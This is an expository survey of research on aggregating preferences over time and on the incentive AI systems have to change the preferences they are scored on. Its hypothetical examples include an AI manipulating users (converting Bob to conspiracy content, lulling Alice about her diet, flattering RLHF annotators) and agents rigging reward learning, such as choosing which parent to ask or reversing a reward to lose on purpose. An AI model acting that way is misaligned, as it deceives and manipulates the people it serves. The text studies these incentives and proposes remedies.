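Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows why this assumption is a problem for a system that serves people or goals with different discount factors.

In Pitis's main example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00 in total. Playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

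Pitis proves that no Markovian reward can avoid such problems in general. The proof assumes that the individual and combined preferences follow expected utility theory, that plans stay best as time passes, and that the combined preference is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It also assumes that everyone has some influence and that discount factors may differ. These conditions can all be met if the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, which is the same solution as Millner and Heal's. In the example, play's weight falls to 0.5 and work's to 0.9 after the first day. The agent then starts work, because that is worth 2.70 and one more day of play is worth 2.68. The agent has to store only one extra number per objective.

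The drawback is that the preferences on the first day govern everything that follows. Pitis therefore suggests historical discounting, in which past preferences gradually lose their influence on the weights. Each new weight is a mixture of the inherited weight, with share $\eta$, and a weight that reflects current preferences, with share $1-\eta$.

In a second version of the example, the agent's preferences shift over the first ten days, until it values play only once every ten days. With $\eta = 1$, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its first-day preferences. With $\eta = 0.98$, it plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan eventually follows the later preferences but is still worth 3.198 by the first-day preferences. With $\eta = 0$, the agent plays for the first five days, and the value falls to 2.635.

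### Different forecasts

People who share an AI system may also disagree about what is going to happen. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, when each person judges by their own forecasts. They prove that at every step such a policy must maximise a sum of the form

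$$\sum_j w_j\, P_j(\text{observations so far})\; \mathbb{E}_j[U_j]$$

for some starting weights $w_j$. Here $P_j$ is the probability that person $j$'s original beliefs gave to what the system has since observed, and $\mathbb{E}_j[U_j]$ is the utility that person $j$ would now expect. The system therefore gives more weight to people whose forecasts turn out to be better. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is the fixed weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem.

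Their example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. With equal, fixed weights, the robot splits the cake and each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this policy to the split.

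The formula produces this bet by multiplying Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1 if the cake is red. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20.

The shift can become extreme over many observations, even when the forecasts differ only moderately. Suppose Alice gives each of ten events a 60% chance, Bob gives each a 40% chance, and both treat the events as independent. If all ten happen, Alice's weight grows to about 58 times Bob's.

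Critch and Russell hope that policies like this will make shared AI systems more attractive, so that rival countries build one together instead of racing to build their own. But Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and the split produces 40. Pitis argues that when a system knows more than the people it serves, it would be better to bring their forecasts together than to let them bet. The loser may also refuse to honour the agreement, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach depends on people continuing to uphold it.

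### Owners and users who select the training data

Language models increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote, and people influence which of that text survives. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated decision by two parties with fixed preferences. In each round, the owner selects some of the model's outputs and trains the next model on them. The public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share and keep, and these join the pool of data. Both selections follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the probability of keeping an output with reward $r$ is roughly proportional to $e^r$. Small advantages in reward therefore compound from round to round.

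Falahati and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the owner and the public have the same favourite outputs, the model converges on those and loses all other variety. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared favourites survive. If they have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites survive, and the public's preferences only determine which of them become most common.

They also prove an impossibility theorem. If the owner and the public have different sets of favourites, the process cannot have all three of these properties:

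- Outputs that are favourites of only one party keep a share of the model's behaviour.
- The two parties have equal influence.
- The final result doesn't depend on the model's starting behaviour.

The owner's advantage depends on how the public's choices feed back into training. Suppose both selections carried over fully to the next model and each drew on a large pool. Each round would multiply an output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r_O}$ for the owner and another proportional to $e^{r_P}$ for the public. The order of these multiplications doesn't matter, so the model would converge on the outputs with the highest total reward, $r_O + r_P$. If the owner gave three outputs rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, and the public gave them 0, 1.5 and 2, the model would converge on the second output, which neither ranks first.

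The experiments don't show which description is more accurate. In one, Falahati and colleagues repeatedly retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with an owner and a public who preferred answers of different lengths. When their preferred lengths didn't overlap, the answers settled at around four words. The public wanted five or six, but the paper gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words would be a compromise under the first range but would satisfy only the owner under the second.

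The impossibility also depends on one party selecting after the other. Suppose instead that the owner and the public each selected half of the training data from the same large pool. If there were only two outputs, and each party preferred a different one equally strongly, the model would settle on producing each half the time, whatever mixture it started from. In that simple case, all three properties hold. Falahati and colleagues leave for future work the case where the model's outputs also change what the owner and the public want.

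## How serving future preferences creates a reason to change them

The rules for sequences of decisions mostly take people's preferences as given, but decisions can change preferences. A town that builds cycle lanes may end up with more residents who want cycle lanes. A system that tries to satisfy people over many years can therefore raise its score either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want.

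### When each decision changes the voters

Parkes and Procaccia, in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, model this with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of planning under uncertainty. Their version, the social choice Markov decision process, has four parts:

- The state is the current preference profile.
- An action is the choice of one alternative.
- After each choice, every person's ranking may change, with probabilities that depend on that person's current ranking and on the alternative chosen.
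- Each choice earns a reward that depends on the profile, and later rewards count for less.

In this model, a policy assigns an alternative to every profile, just as a voting rule does. Theorists can therefore test policies against the usual requirements for voting rules.

Parkes and Procaccia's main example is MoveOn, an advocacy group with millions of members and only a few staff. Each campaign shifts members' preferences, and the shift should affect which cause the group chooses next. The staff also have to choose a reward function, which might give a reward of 1 whenever the group picks the staff's favourite cause, or whenever it picks a Condorcet winner. Under the Condorcet reward, a period without a Condorcet winner earns nothing, so the policy gains by choosing causes that shift members' preferences so that there is a Condorcet winner in later periods.

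Parkes and Procaccia warn that the policy with the highest reward may break basic voting requirements. They therefore impose some of these requirements, such as unanimity, as constraints, and show how to compute the best policy under such a constraint. With three causes and 100 members there are about $10^{78}$ profiles, far too many to examine. But if all members change their minds in the same way, only the number of members who hold each ranking matters, which leaves fewer than 100 million cases.

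The unanimity constraint limits what the group may choose given its members' current preferences, but not how those preferences came about. Suppose the staff want cause A and every member prefers B to A. The policy can't choose A yet. But if campaigning for a third cause, C, tends to make some members stop preferring B to A, the policy can choose C first and A later.

### Overriding a unanimous preference

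*Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) replaces the rankings with numerical utilities. The reward in each period is the total utility people get from the decision under their preferences at that time. The best policy maximises the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted.

Kulkarni and Neth derive this reward from four conditions: unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives, equal treatment of people, and indifference to where each person's zero point lies and to the size of the common unit. Together they require the reward to rank the alternatives in any one profile by total utility. Kulkarni and Neth treat the conditions as enough to fix a single formula for all profiles, but the conditions never compare one profile with another. A reward that added a bonus of 10 whenever everybody agreed would still satisfy all four, and it would give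 the system an extra reason to produce agreement. Counting a unit of satisfaction the same before and after people's preferences change is therefore a further assumption, and the choice of long-run policy depends on it.

Parkes and Procaccia consider unanimity self-evidently desirable at every step, and say that MoveOn's members would be outraged if the group violated it. Kulkarni and Neth disagree, arguing that a policy that maximises long-run welfare will often choose an option that everyone currently likes less because of its later effects.

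Suppose everyone values x at 2 and y at 1. Choosing x leaves these values unchanged, but after one period of y, everyone values y at 5. If each period counts 90% as much as the one before, choosing x forever is worth 20 per person and choosing y forever is worth 46.

In Kulkarni and Neth's model, the state consists only of people's utilities, so an option can affect the future only by changing those utilities. Whenever the best policy overrides a unanimous preference, it does so because of what people will want afterwards. This differs from ordinary patience, as when a patient takes an unpleasant medicine for the sake of later health. The calculation would be the same whether option y were opera or a gambling app.

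### Voting rules that steer towards agreement

Some classical voting rules can be read as policies of this kind. In *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*, Boutilier and Procaccia start from the idea that a voting rule should pick the option closest to being everyone's first choice. If we measure closeness by how many voters would have to change their ranking, we get plurality, which counts first places. If we measure it by the total number of places the option would have to climb across all ballots, we get Borda's rule.

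Boutilier and Procaccia prove that such rules are exactly the best policies of a suitably built social choice Markov decision process. The reward in each period is the number of voters whose first choice wins. Whenever an option wins, each voter who doesn't already rank it first may start to, and is less likely to do so the further their ranking is from one with that option on top.

The 21 ballots that elected A, B or C depending on the rule illustrate this for Borda's rule. In this example, each period counts 90% as much as the one before. In the process that matches Borda's rule, a voter's chance of switching to the winner each period is 44% if they rank it second, 17% if third and 7% if last. If all 21 voters were satisfied from the start, the total reward would be 210. The table shows the results if the same candidate wins every time.

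| Candidate | Voters satisfied at first | Expected loss while others switch | Long-run reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 78 | 132 |
| B | 7 | 38 | 172 |
| C | 6 | 50 | 160 |
| D | 0 | 86 | 124 |

A satisfies the most voters in the first period, but its 13 opponents all rank it last and take a long time to win over. B is the best choice, and also wins under Borda's rule, because most of the voters who don't rank it first rank it second.

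Boutilier and Procaccia describe such policies as balancing immediate satisfaction against "nudging" society towards consensus. That can be a reasonable goal, and they mention juries that must reach a unanimous verdict. But they chose the switching probabilities to make the theorem true, and they call their result a proof of concept, so it isn't evidence that real voters change their minds like this.

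### Five voters and a campaign

In that process, people come to prefer an option merely because it wins. A system could also deliberately convert them. Suppose three of five voters want X, two want Y, and each satisfied voter counts 1 per period. Choosing X every time yields $3T$ over $T$ periods. Now suppose the system can first run a one-period campaign that converts both Y supporters to X, though nobody is satisfied during that period. All five voters are then satisfied in every remaining period, for a total of $5(T-1)$.

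The campaign is better if

$$5(T-1) > 3T, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad T > 2.5$$

so it pays from the third period on, by 10 to 9. Over ten periods it wins by 45 to 30.

The campaign can be worth running even if it usually fails to convert people. If it converts each Y supporter with probability $q$, the expected total is $(3+2q)(T-1)$, and the campaign is worth running when $q$ exceeds $3/(2(T-1))$. This threshold is about 17% over ten periods and 5% over 31.

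The total also counts satisfied voters regardless of which side changed its preference. Converting the three X supporters to Y would satisfy all five voters, just as converting the Y supporters to X would. If converting the X supporters took one period and converting the Y supporters took two, the best policy by this measure would be to convert the majority.

### The argument in general

The reasoning doesn't depend on the details of the example:

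1. The system's score depends on how well its later decisions satisfy the preferences people have at that time.
2. The system's actions can change those preferences.
3. Some preference profiles are easier to satisfy than others.
4. The system chooses its actions for their total effect over time.
5. So whenever moving people to an easier profile gains more than it costs, the best plan changes their preferences.

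If behaviour that changes people's preferences tends to earn a higher score, training will reinforce that behaviour. This is true even if nobody programs the system to manipulate people, and even if the system has no wish to do so and no explicit model of anyone's psychology.

Premise 3 is especially easy to meet in a group. Klassen and colleagues point out that people who want similar things may be easier to satisfy, so a system could gain by manipulating people into wanting similar things. For example, a system that alternates between pizza lovers and curry lovers disappoints someone at every dinner, but if everyone comes to love pizza, it can serve pizza every time. Klassen and colleagues add that a system might also shift a group's preferences by influencing who belongs to it.

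An AI system can have a reason to change preferences even when it serves only one person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, so it calms her worries about her health, which satisfies her more than constant encouragement of good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

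Premise 4 can hold even for systems that seem to consider only the next step. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a video site that always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the longest total viewing session. Each choice looks short-sighted, but the prediction covers everything the user watches afterwards. If the site keeps retraining on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, its recommendations approach those of a system that plans the whole session.

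The argument establishes that the system has a reason to change preferences, but not that every such change is harmful. Teachers and therapists also change what people want. Several other ways of scoring the system would make one of the premises false, but each has its own drawbacks.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

Any system that people use will affect them, so a precise version of the argument has to define influence relative to some alternative. Carroll and colleagues do this with a model they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It tracks the state of the world and a person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes everything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the same model could describe a whole society,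 with $\theta$ standing for its combined preferences.

The model can apply any of a person's reward functions to any moment, including moments when the person is in a different cognitive state, so it can represent what Alice now thinks of a future in which she no longer cares about her health.

The point of comparison is the no-action baseline, the course that the person's cognitive state would have taken if the system had done nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes any other course more or less likely than it was under the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for that objective influences the person:

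$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad\text{for every best policy } \pi^*$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of periods the system plans for, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. There is no influence incentive if at least one of the best policies leaves people's preferences on their original course. In the five-voter example, the incentive appears at the third period if the voters would otherwise have kept their preferences.

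This broad definition covers both helpful and harmful influence, including preventing a change that would otherwise have happened. It also covers side effects. If a system were scored only on how unpredictably it behaved, and unpredictable behaviour happened to make people anxious, it would have an influence incentive under this definition. Carroll and colleagues chose a broad definition because they doubt that accidental influence is generally harmless.

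The baseline can be hard to specify. A social media feed has to show something, and it isn't obvious which selection of posts amounts to doing nothing. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Bob starts in his natural state, in which he strongly objects to such content. Showing it to him makes him a conspiracy theorist in the next period, when he would strongly want it. Leaving him alone returns him to his natural state.

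| Bob's state | Value of being left alone | Value of conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system aims to maximise the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made in the state he is in at the time. Leaving him alone for $H$ periods yields $10H$. Showing him the content in every period yields $-100$ in the first and $100$ in each later one, which totals $100H-200$. Over two periods, leaving him alone gives the higher total (20 versus 0). Over three, showing the content does (100 versus 30), as it does at every longer horizon.

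A defender of this objective could say that if the numbers are right, converting Bob is best because he benefits so much afterwards. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes both that we can add up a person's evaluations over time and that the natural Bob's 100 and the conspiracy theorist's 100 measure the same amount. Both assumptions are controversial. Comparing one person's utility at two times raises much the same difficulty as comparing two people's, except that here the system decides which of the two Bobs will exist.

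Another possible reply is that −100 understates the natural Bob's objection, because he should also count the years he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. With a horizon of ten periods, the system would leave him alone only if he rated the first exposure below −800. But then the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings too, and the natural Bob would have to respond again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting between a person's different selves and see no point at which it would stop.

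### Why a longer horizon makes influence pay

In both examples, influence causes a fixed loss and a benefit that recurs every period. Carroll and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a person with two possible cognitive states, original and influenced, in a setting with finitely many states and no randomness. The influenced state is permanent.

Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per period once the person is in the influenced state than any policy could earn by leaving the person in the original state. Then scoring each period by the person's evaluation at that time creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

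The proof uses the same arithmetic as the five-voter example. Reaching the influenced state takes a fixed number of periods, so the loss along the way is bounded. If the average gain afterwards is at least $\epsilon$ per period, the total gain is at least about $\epsilon H$, which exceeds any fixed loss when $H is large enough. For the five voters, the loss is 5 and the gain is 2 per period, so the campaign produces a net gain once $2T$ is more than 5.

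The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Bob's case doesn't meet it, because he recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone, but the system still has an incentive to change his preferences. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the horizon must be. If influence is slow and the gain is small, the horizon might have to be longer than any that developers would use.

A short horizon isn't always safer. Clickbait gets more clicks today but disillusions users, so they engage less later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it doesn't account for that later drop. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem. But a longer horizon also lets a system learn to influence users over many steps, such as by building an addictive habit.

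### Scoring by current or final preferences

The objective in the theorem and in Bob's example is a current-preference objective, which judges each period by the preferences the person has in that period:

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world in period $t$ and $a_t$ is the system's action. Kulkarni and Neth's reward does the same for a group. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are close to this objective as well, because they count each click when the user makes it.

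If a system is scored on how people judge each moment as they experience it, it can raise its score by changing their preferences so that they give higher ratings later. In an extreme case from Carroll and colleagues, a person values inaction at 5 and an intrusive action at 0. After the intrusive action, the person values inaction at 25 and the intrusive action at 20. In either state, the person would rather the system did nothing. But over ten periods, doing nothing yields a total of 50, while acting in the first nine periods and then stopping yields 185.

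This case is worse than the one over which Kulkarni and Neth disagree with Parkes and Procaccia, where people who disliked y at first were glad of it later. Here the person objects to the action both before and after it, but the best policy still takes it because the person gives higher scores in the altered state.

A final-preference objective judges the whole history by the preferences the person has at the end, replacing every $\theta$ in the formula with $\theta_H$. The rationale is that people often judge best in hindsight. But this objective ignores the person's original objections, which had discouraged influence over short horizons. With a single period, showing Bob the conspiracy content now scores 100, because he judges it after it has converted him, while leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues call this objective a "carte blanche" for influence.

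Suppose the system serving the five voters chooses X for nine periods and runs its campaign in the tenth. This plan scores 27 by the preferences people had at the time, compared with 30 for choosing X throughout. It scores 45 by their final preferences, because the two former Y supporters now approve of nine decisions they originally disliked.

### Why RLHF resembles final-preference scoring

Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF to the final-preference objective because annotators judge an answer after they have read it. An answer that is flattering, sounds authoritative or has a hidden flaw can change their view before they choose, and the reward model learns only from the changed view. Training then rewards any quality that persuades annotators to pick the answer, including ones they would have rejected before reading it.

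The comparison treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action, so an answer can change the annotator's mind while they are still reading it. Carroll and colleagues concede that this stretches the idea of preference change. Much of what changes during reading is the annotator's beliefs, and an accurate answer should change those too. The comparison also assumes that annotators start judging each set of answers in the same frame of mind.

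They also offer a reading in which a whole answer is a single action. Standard RLHF then trains the model only to make its next answer score well. The model has no reason to accept a lower score on one answer to make the user easier to please later, though it still has a reason to make each answer flattering. Training on ratings that users give to whole conversations at the end would be closer to final-preference scoring, while training the model to maximise the sum of ratings given after each reply would be closer to current-preference scoring.

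In either case, annotators' judgments determine the score, so the direct incentive is to influence annotators. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model treats its users the same way.

Real training probably doesn't match any of these objectives exactly. Reward models usually have no information about an annotator's state of mind, so their scores mix judgments made in many different states. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that pooling different people's comparisons amounts to Borda's rule. Carroll and colleagues cite this result but know of no similarly simple description for a mixture of states of mind. They think such a mixture is unlikely to correctly balance a person's earlier and later preferences by accident.

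## Rules meant to remove the incentive, and what each costs

The argument that a system gains by changing people's preferences has several premises, and each suggests a way to block the argument. Developers can change which preferences count toward the system's score, forbid the system from altering preferences, limit how far ahead it plans, or try to make all preferences equally easy to satisfy.

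### Freezing the first preferences

One option is to judge every period by the preferences people had at the start:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is a person's initial cognitive state or, for a group, the initial preference profile.

Scoring outcomes by first-day preferences removes the benefit of the campaign in the five-voter example, because the two Y supporters still count as wanting Y after the campaign converts them to X. Over ten periods, running the campaign scores 27, compared with 30 for choosing X throughout.

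Now suppose there is no campaign, but after five periods two of the X supporters think it over and come to prefer Y. Four of the five voters now want Y. The frozen score still counts three votes for X, so the system keeps choosing X and satisfies only one voter per period. The number of satisfied voters, summed over all ten periods, is 20, while a system that followed the change would have reached 35. This is lock-in, which means holding behaviour or preferences to an earlier state despite later legitimate change.

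Ordinary training can reward a system according to a user's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward model from a user's current preferences, then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations to score well on it. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot learns to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

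Groups have an extra problem because their members change, so a frozen profile gives newcomers no vote and keeps counting people who have left. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites surveys showing that values differ between generations.

A system may also try to stop people from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person playing a cooking game. The person at first enjoys only delivering plates of soup, but comes to enjoy whatever they do, so putting one onion in a pot would shift half of their enjoyment to that task. A robot that serves the person's initial preferences would therefore block them from using the onion, even when using it would raise their score in the game.

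Periodic retraining doesn't necessarily help. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers first learn his preferences, the system keeps showing him conspiracy content, and he asks for more when they check his preferences again.

A more flexible version updates the frozen preferences at every step, planning at each time $t$ as if the current preferences $\theta_t$ will last. It never runs the campaign, and it switches to Y as soon as four voters want Y. But it can still lock people in through decisions that are hard to reverse. If it could earn a small bonus by signing a ten-period contract for X, it would sign on the first day, even if it could predict that two voters were about to change their minds.

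### Frozen preferences can still reward changing someone

A system can have an incentive to influence preferences even when they don't affect its score. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition now. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but he will hate being a poet if he becomes one.

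Suppose Derek initially rates each year as a poet at 10 and any other year at 0. Ten years of poetry score 100 by those initial preferences, so the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. But once he is a poet, his preferences change, and he rates each of those years at −10. The assistant gains nothing from this change, but it can't give him the life he initially wanted without causing him to stop wanting it. Carroll and colleagues note that the result is the same however unhappy he later becomes.

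Sometimes an assistant can satisfy a preference only by changing it. In another of their examples, which they admit is rather implausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant can get him to drink two only by making him anxious enough to want three. The result is perfect by his original preferences, but with his new ones he rates it much lower than he rated his original situation.

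### Following the course people would have taken

To avoid lock-in, developers could use the preferences people would have had at each moment under the no-action baseline:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The system can't change these preferences, because they are the ones people would have had if it had done nothing. The campaign still doesn't raise the score. If two X supporters would have switched to Y on their own, the score counts them as Y supporters, and the total of satisfied voters is 35.

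But suppose they changed their minds because the system truthfully answered a question about X. Without the system they would still want X, so the system keeps choosing X against the wishes of four out of five voters. The rule disregards everything people learn from the system, however good their reasons for changing their minds.

The baseline may also be bad. If a false rumour would have turned the voters against X, the system has to act as if they opposed X, even if its answers have already corrected the rumour. The longer people use a system, the harder it becomes to estimate what they would have wanted without it.

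Nor does the baseline help Derek. Left alone, he would have kept his ambition, so the system still pushes him into poetry.

### Forbidding any influence

A stricter rule allows only policies that leave the course of people's preferences exactly as it would have been, and maximises current satisfaction among those:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

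This rules out the campaign directly. It also protects Derek, because encouraging him would change his preferences.

By definition, a system that obeys the rule influences no one. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy the rule allows is to do nothing. It would also forbid useful influence, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. In the five-voter example, the system couldn't choose X if seeing X in action made one Y supporter like it slightly more.

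The rule gets harder to obey as a group grows, because almost anything a widely used system does will change somebody's preferences. Developers could apply the rule only to the group's totals, but the system could then switch one person's preference from X to Y and another's from Y to X without breaking it.

### Planning one step ahead

The campaign pays only because the system counts later periods. A one-step objective, also known as a myopic objective, ignores them:

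$$\max_{a_t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)\big] \quad\text{at each } t$$

The campaign satisfies nobody in its first period and X satisfies three voters, so the system chooses X. When four voters want Y, it chooses Y. The system can also share decisions fairly over time, because the Greedy and Proportional Fair rules for repeated decisions use only the past and the present.

The clickbait example shows how a one-step system can lower a user's total ratings. Suppose a user who trusts a news site rates an ordinary story at 5 and a clickbait story at 8. After one clickbait story, the user permanently loses trust and rates ordinary stories at 2 and clickbait at 1. A one-step system picks the story with the highest immediate rating, so it shows clickbait first and ordinary stories from then on. The ratings over ten periods total 26, compared with 50 if the system had shown only ordinary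 stories.

Freezing the user's initial preferences is even worse. The trusting user's ratings favour clickbait in every period, so the system always shows it, and the user's own ratings total 17. The no-action baseline gives the same result if the site shows ordinary news by default, because the user would then have stayed trusting.

The table applies these numbers to each rule and adds what Carroll and colleagues find for Derek.

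| Rule | User's own ratings over ten periods | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences, planning all ten periods | 53 | Left alone |
| Initial preferences | 17 | Pushed into poetry |
| No-action baseline | 17 | Pushed into poetry |
| No departure from the baseline | 50 | Left alone |
| One step ahead | 26 | Pushed into poetry |

The first rule runs the campaign and converts Bob, but it does well in both of these cases. It scores 53 by showing clickbait only in the final period, when lost trust can't affect any later period. A system that looked two periods ahead and replanned each period would never reach a final period, so it would show ordinary stories throughout.

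Two periods are also too few to make the campaign worthwhile, so a two-period horizon avoids both problems in these examples. In general, though, there may be no horizon that avoids both.

In one case constructed by Carroll and colleagues, a system receives a reward of 1 per period for doing nothing. Influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two periods, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, and the system can't stop once it has started. Influence is the better plan for horizons of 6 to 15 periods, and doing nothing is better for shorter and longer ones. In another case, influence is best for every odd horizon and doing nothing for every even one.

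The remaining premise is that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Developers could try to cancel this advantage by scoring each period as a share of the best result possible under the preferences people have at the time. Satisfying three voters when three is the maximum would count the same as satisfying all five, so the campaign would gain nothing. But a system scored this way would have no reason to keep people satisfiable. The news site would do better by destroying its users' trust, because ordinary stories earn 5/8 of the maximum from a trusting user and the full maximum from a disillusioned one.

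### Learning what people want without steering it

So far we have assumed that the system knows everyone's preferences. In practice it has to learn them, and if it acts while it learns, it may be able to affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have.

Let $h$ be the full record of what the system did and observed, and let $\bar R(h)$ be the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the expected result

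$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\big[\bar R(h)\big]$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, from whatever point the system starts. In other words, the system can't steer the expected result.

The process is uninfluenceable if the system only learns facts that are already fixed. Formally, each possible world $\mu$ must come with its own probabilities for the reward functions, and the system's observations must matter only as evidence about which world it is in:

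$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking only reveals what they think. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

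In an intermediate case, the child thinks each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is then one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because if the parents disagree, the choice of whom to ask determines the career.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gains when its side loses. White and black remain equally likely to be the side whose victory earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

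Riggable processes are worse. If asking the mother lowered the child's reward by 1 whichever career it took up, a child who knows both parents' answers would still ask her, since 9 is more than 1. It would give up reward for an answer it could already predict. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either of them. Without an answer, its reward stayed an even mixture of the two careers, so it could go for the banker's money. It expected 4.9 from this but got −0.1 by the reward its parents would have given it.

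Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse. If we allow a large enough set of possible worlds, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, so both lead to the same best behaviour.

The converse is less reassuring than it sounds, because the matching process can be uninfluenceable and still reward something nobody asked for. For the child whose parents answer independently, its reward in worlds where both parents would say "banker" is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

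### Votes that reveal preferences and votes that form them

A vote is also a learning process. It is uninfluenceable if people have settled preferences and a fixed rule determines whom to ask and how to count the answers, because the vote then only reveals facts. Settled preferences aren't enough without the fixed rule, since a system that could ask any one of the five voters and treat the answer as the group's could choose an X supporter.

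The preferences often aren't settled. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences when somebody asks for them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent mortality rate. Answers also depend on the order of the questions, and on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people often come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain.

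Suppose one of the three X supporters is undecided, so her answer determines the majority, and that answer depends on whether the system asks about cost or quality first. A system that can predict which order produces which answer can rig the vote. If it instead assigns equal probability to her two possible answers under each order, it can't steer the expected result, so the vote is unriggable, although the order it picks still determines what she says.

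The system can rig the vote once it can predict the voter's answers. A poll that is safe with a weak model could therefore be unsafe with a stronger one.

The theorem shows that an unriggable vote leads to the same behaviour as a process in which every answer is evidence of a fixed fact. It doesn't settle whether her answer revealed a preference or formed one, or whether that answer should have the authority of a considered preference.

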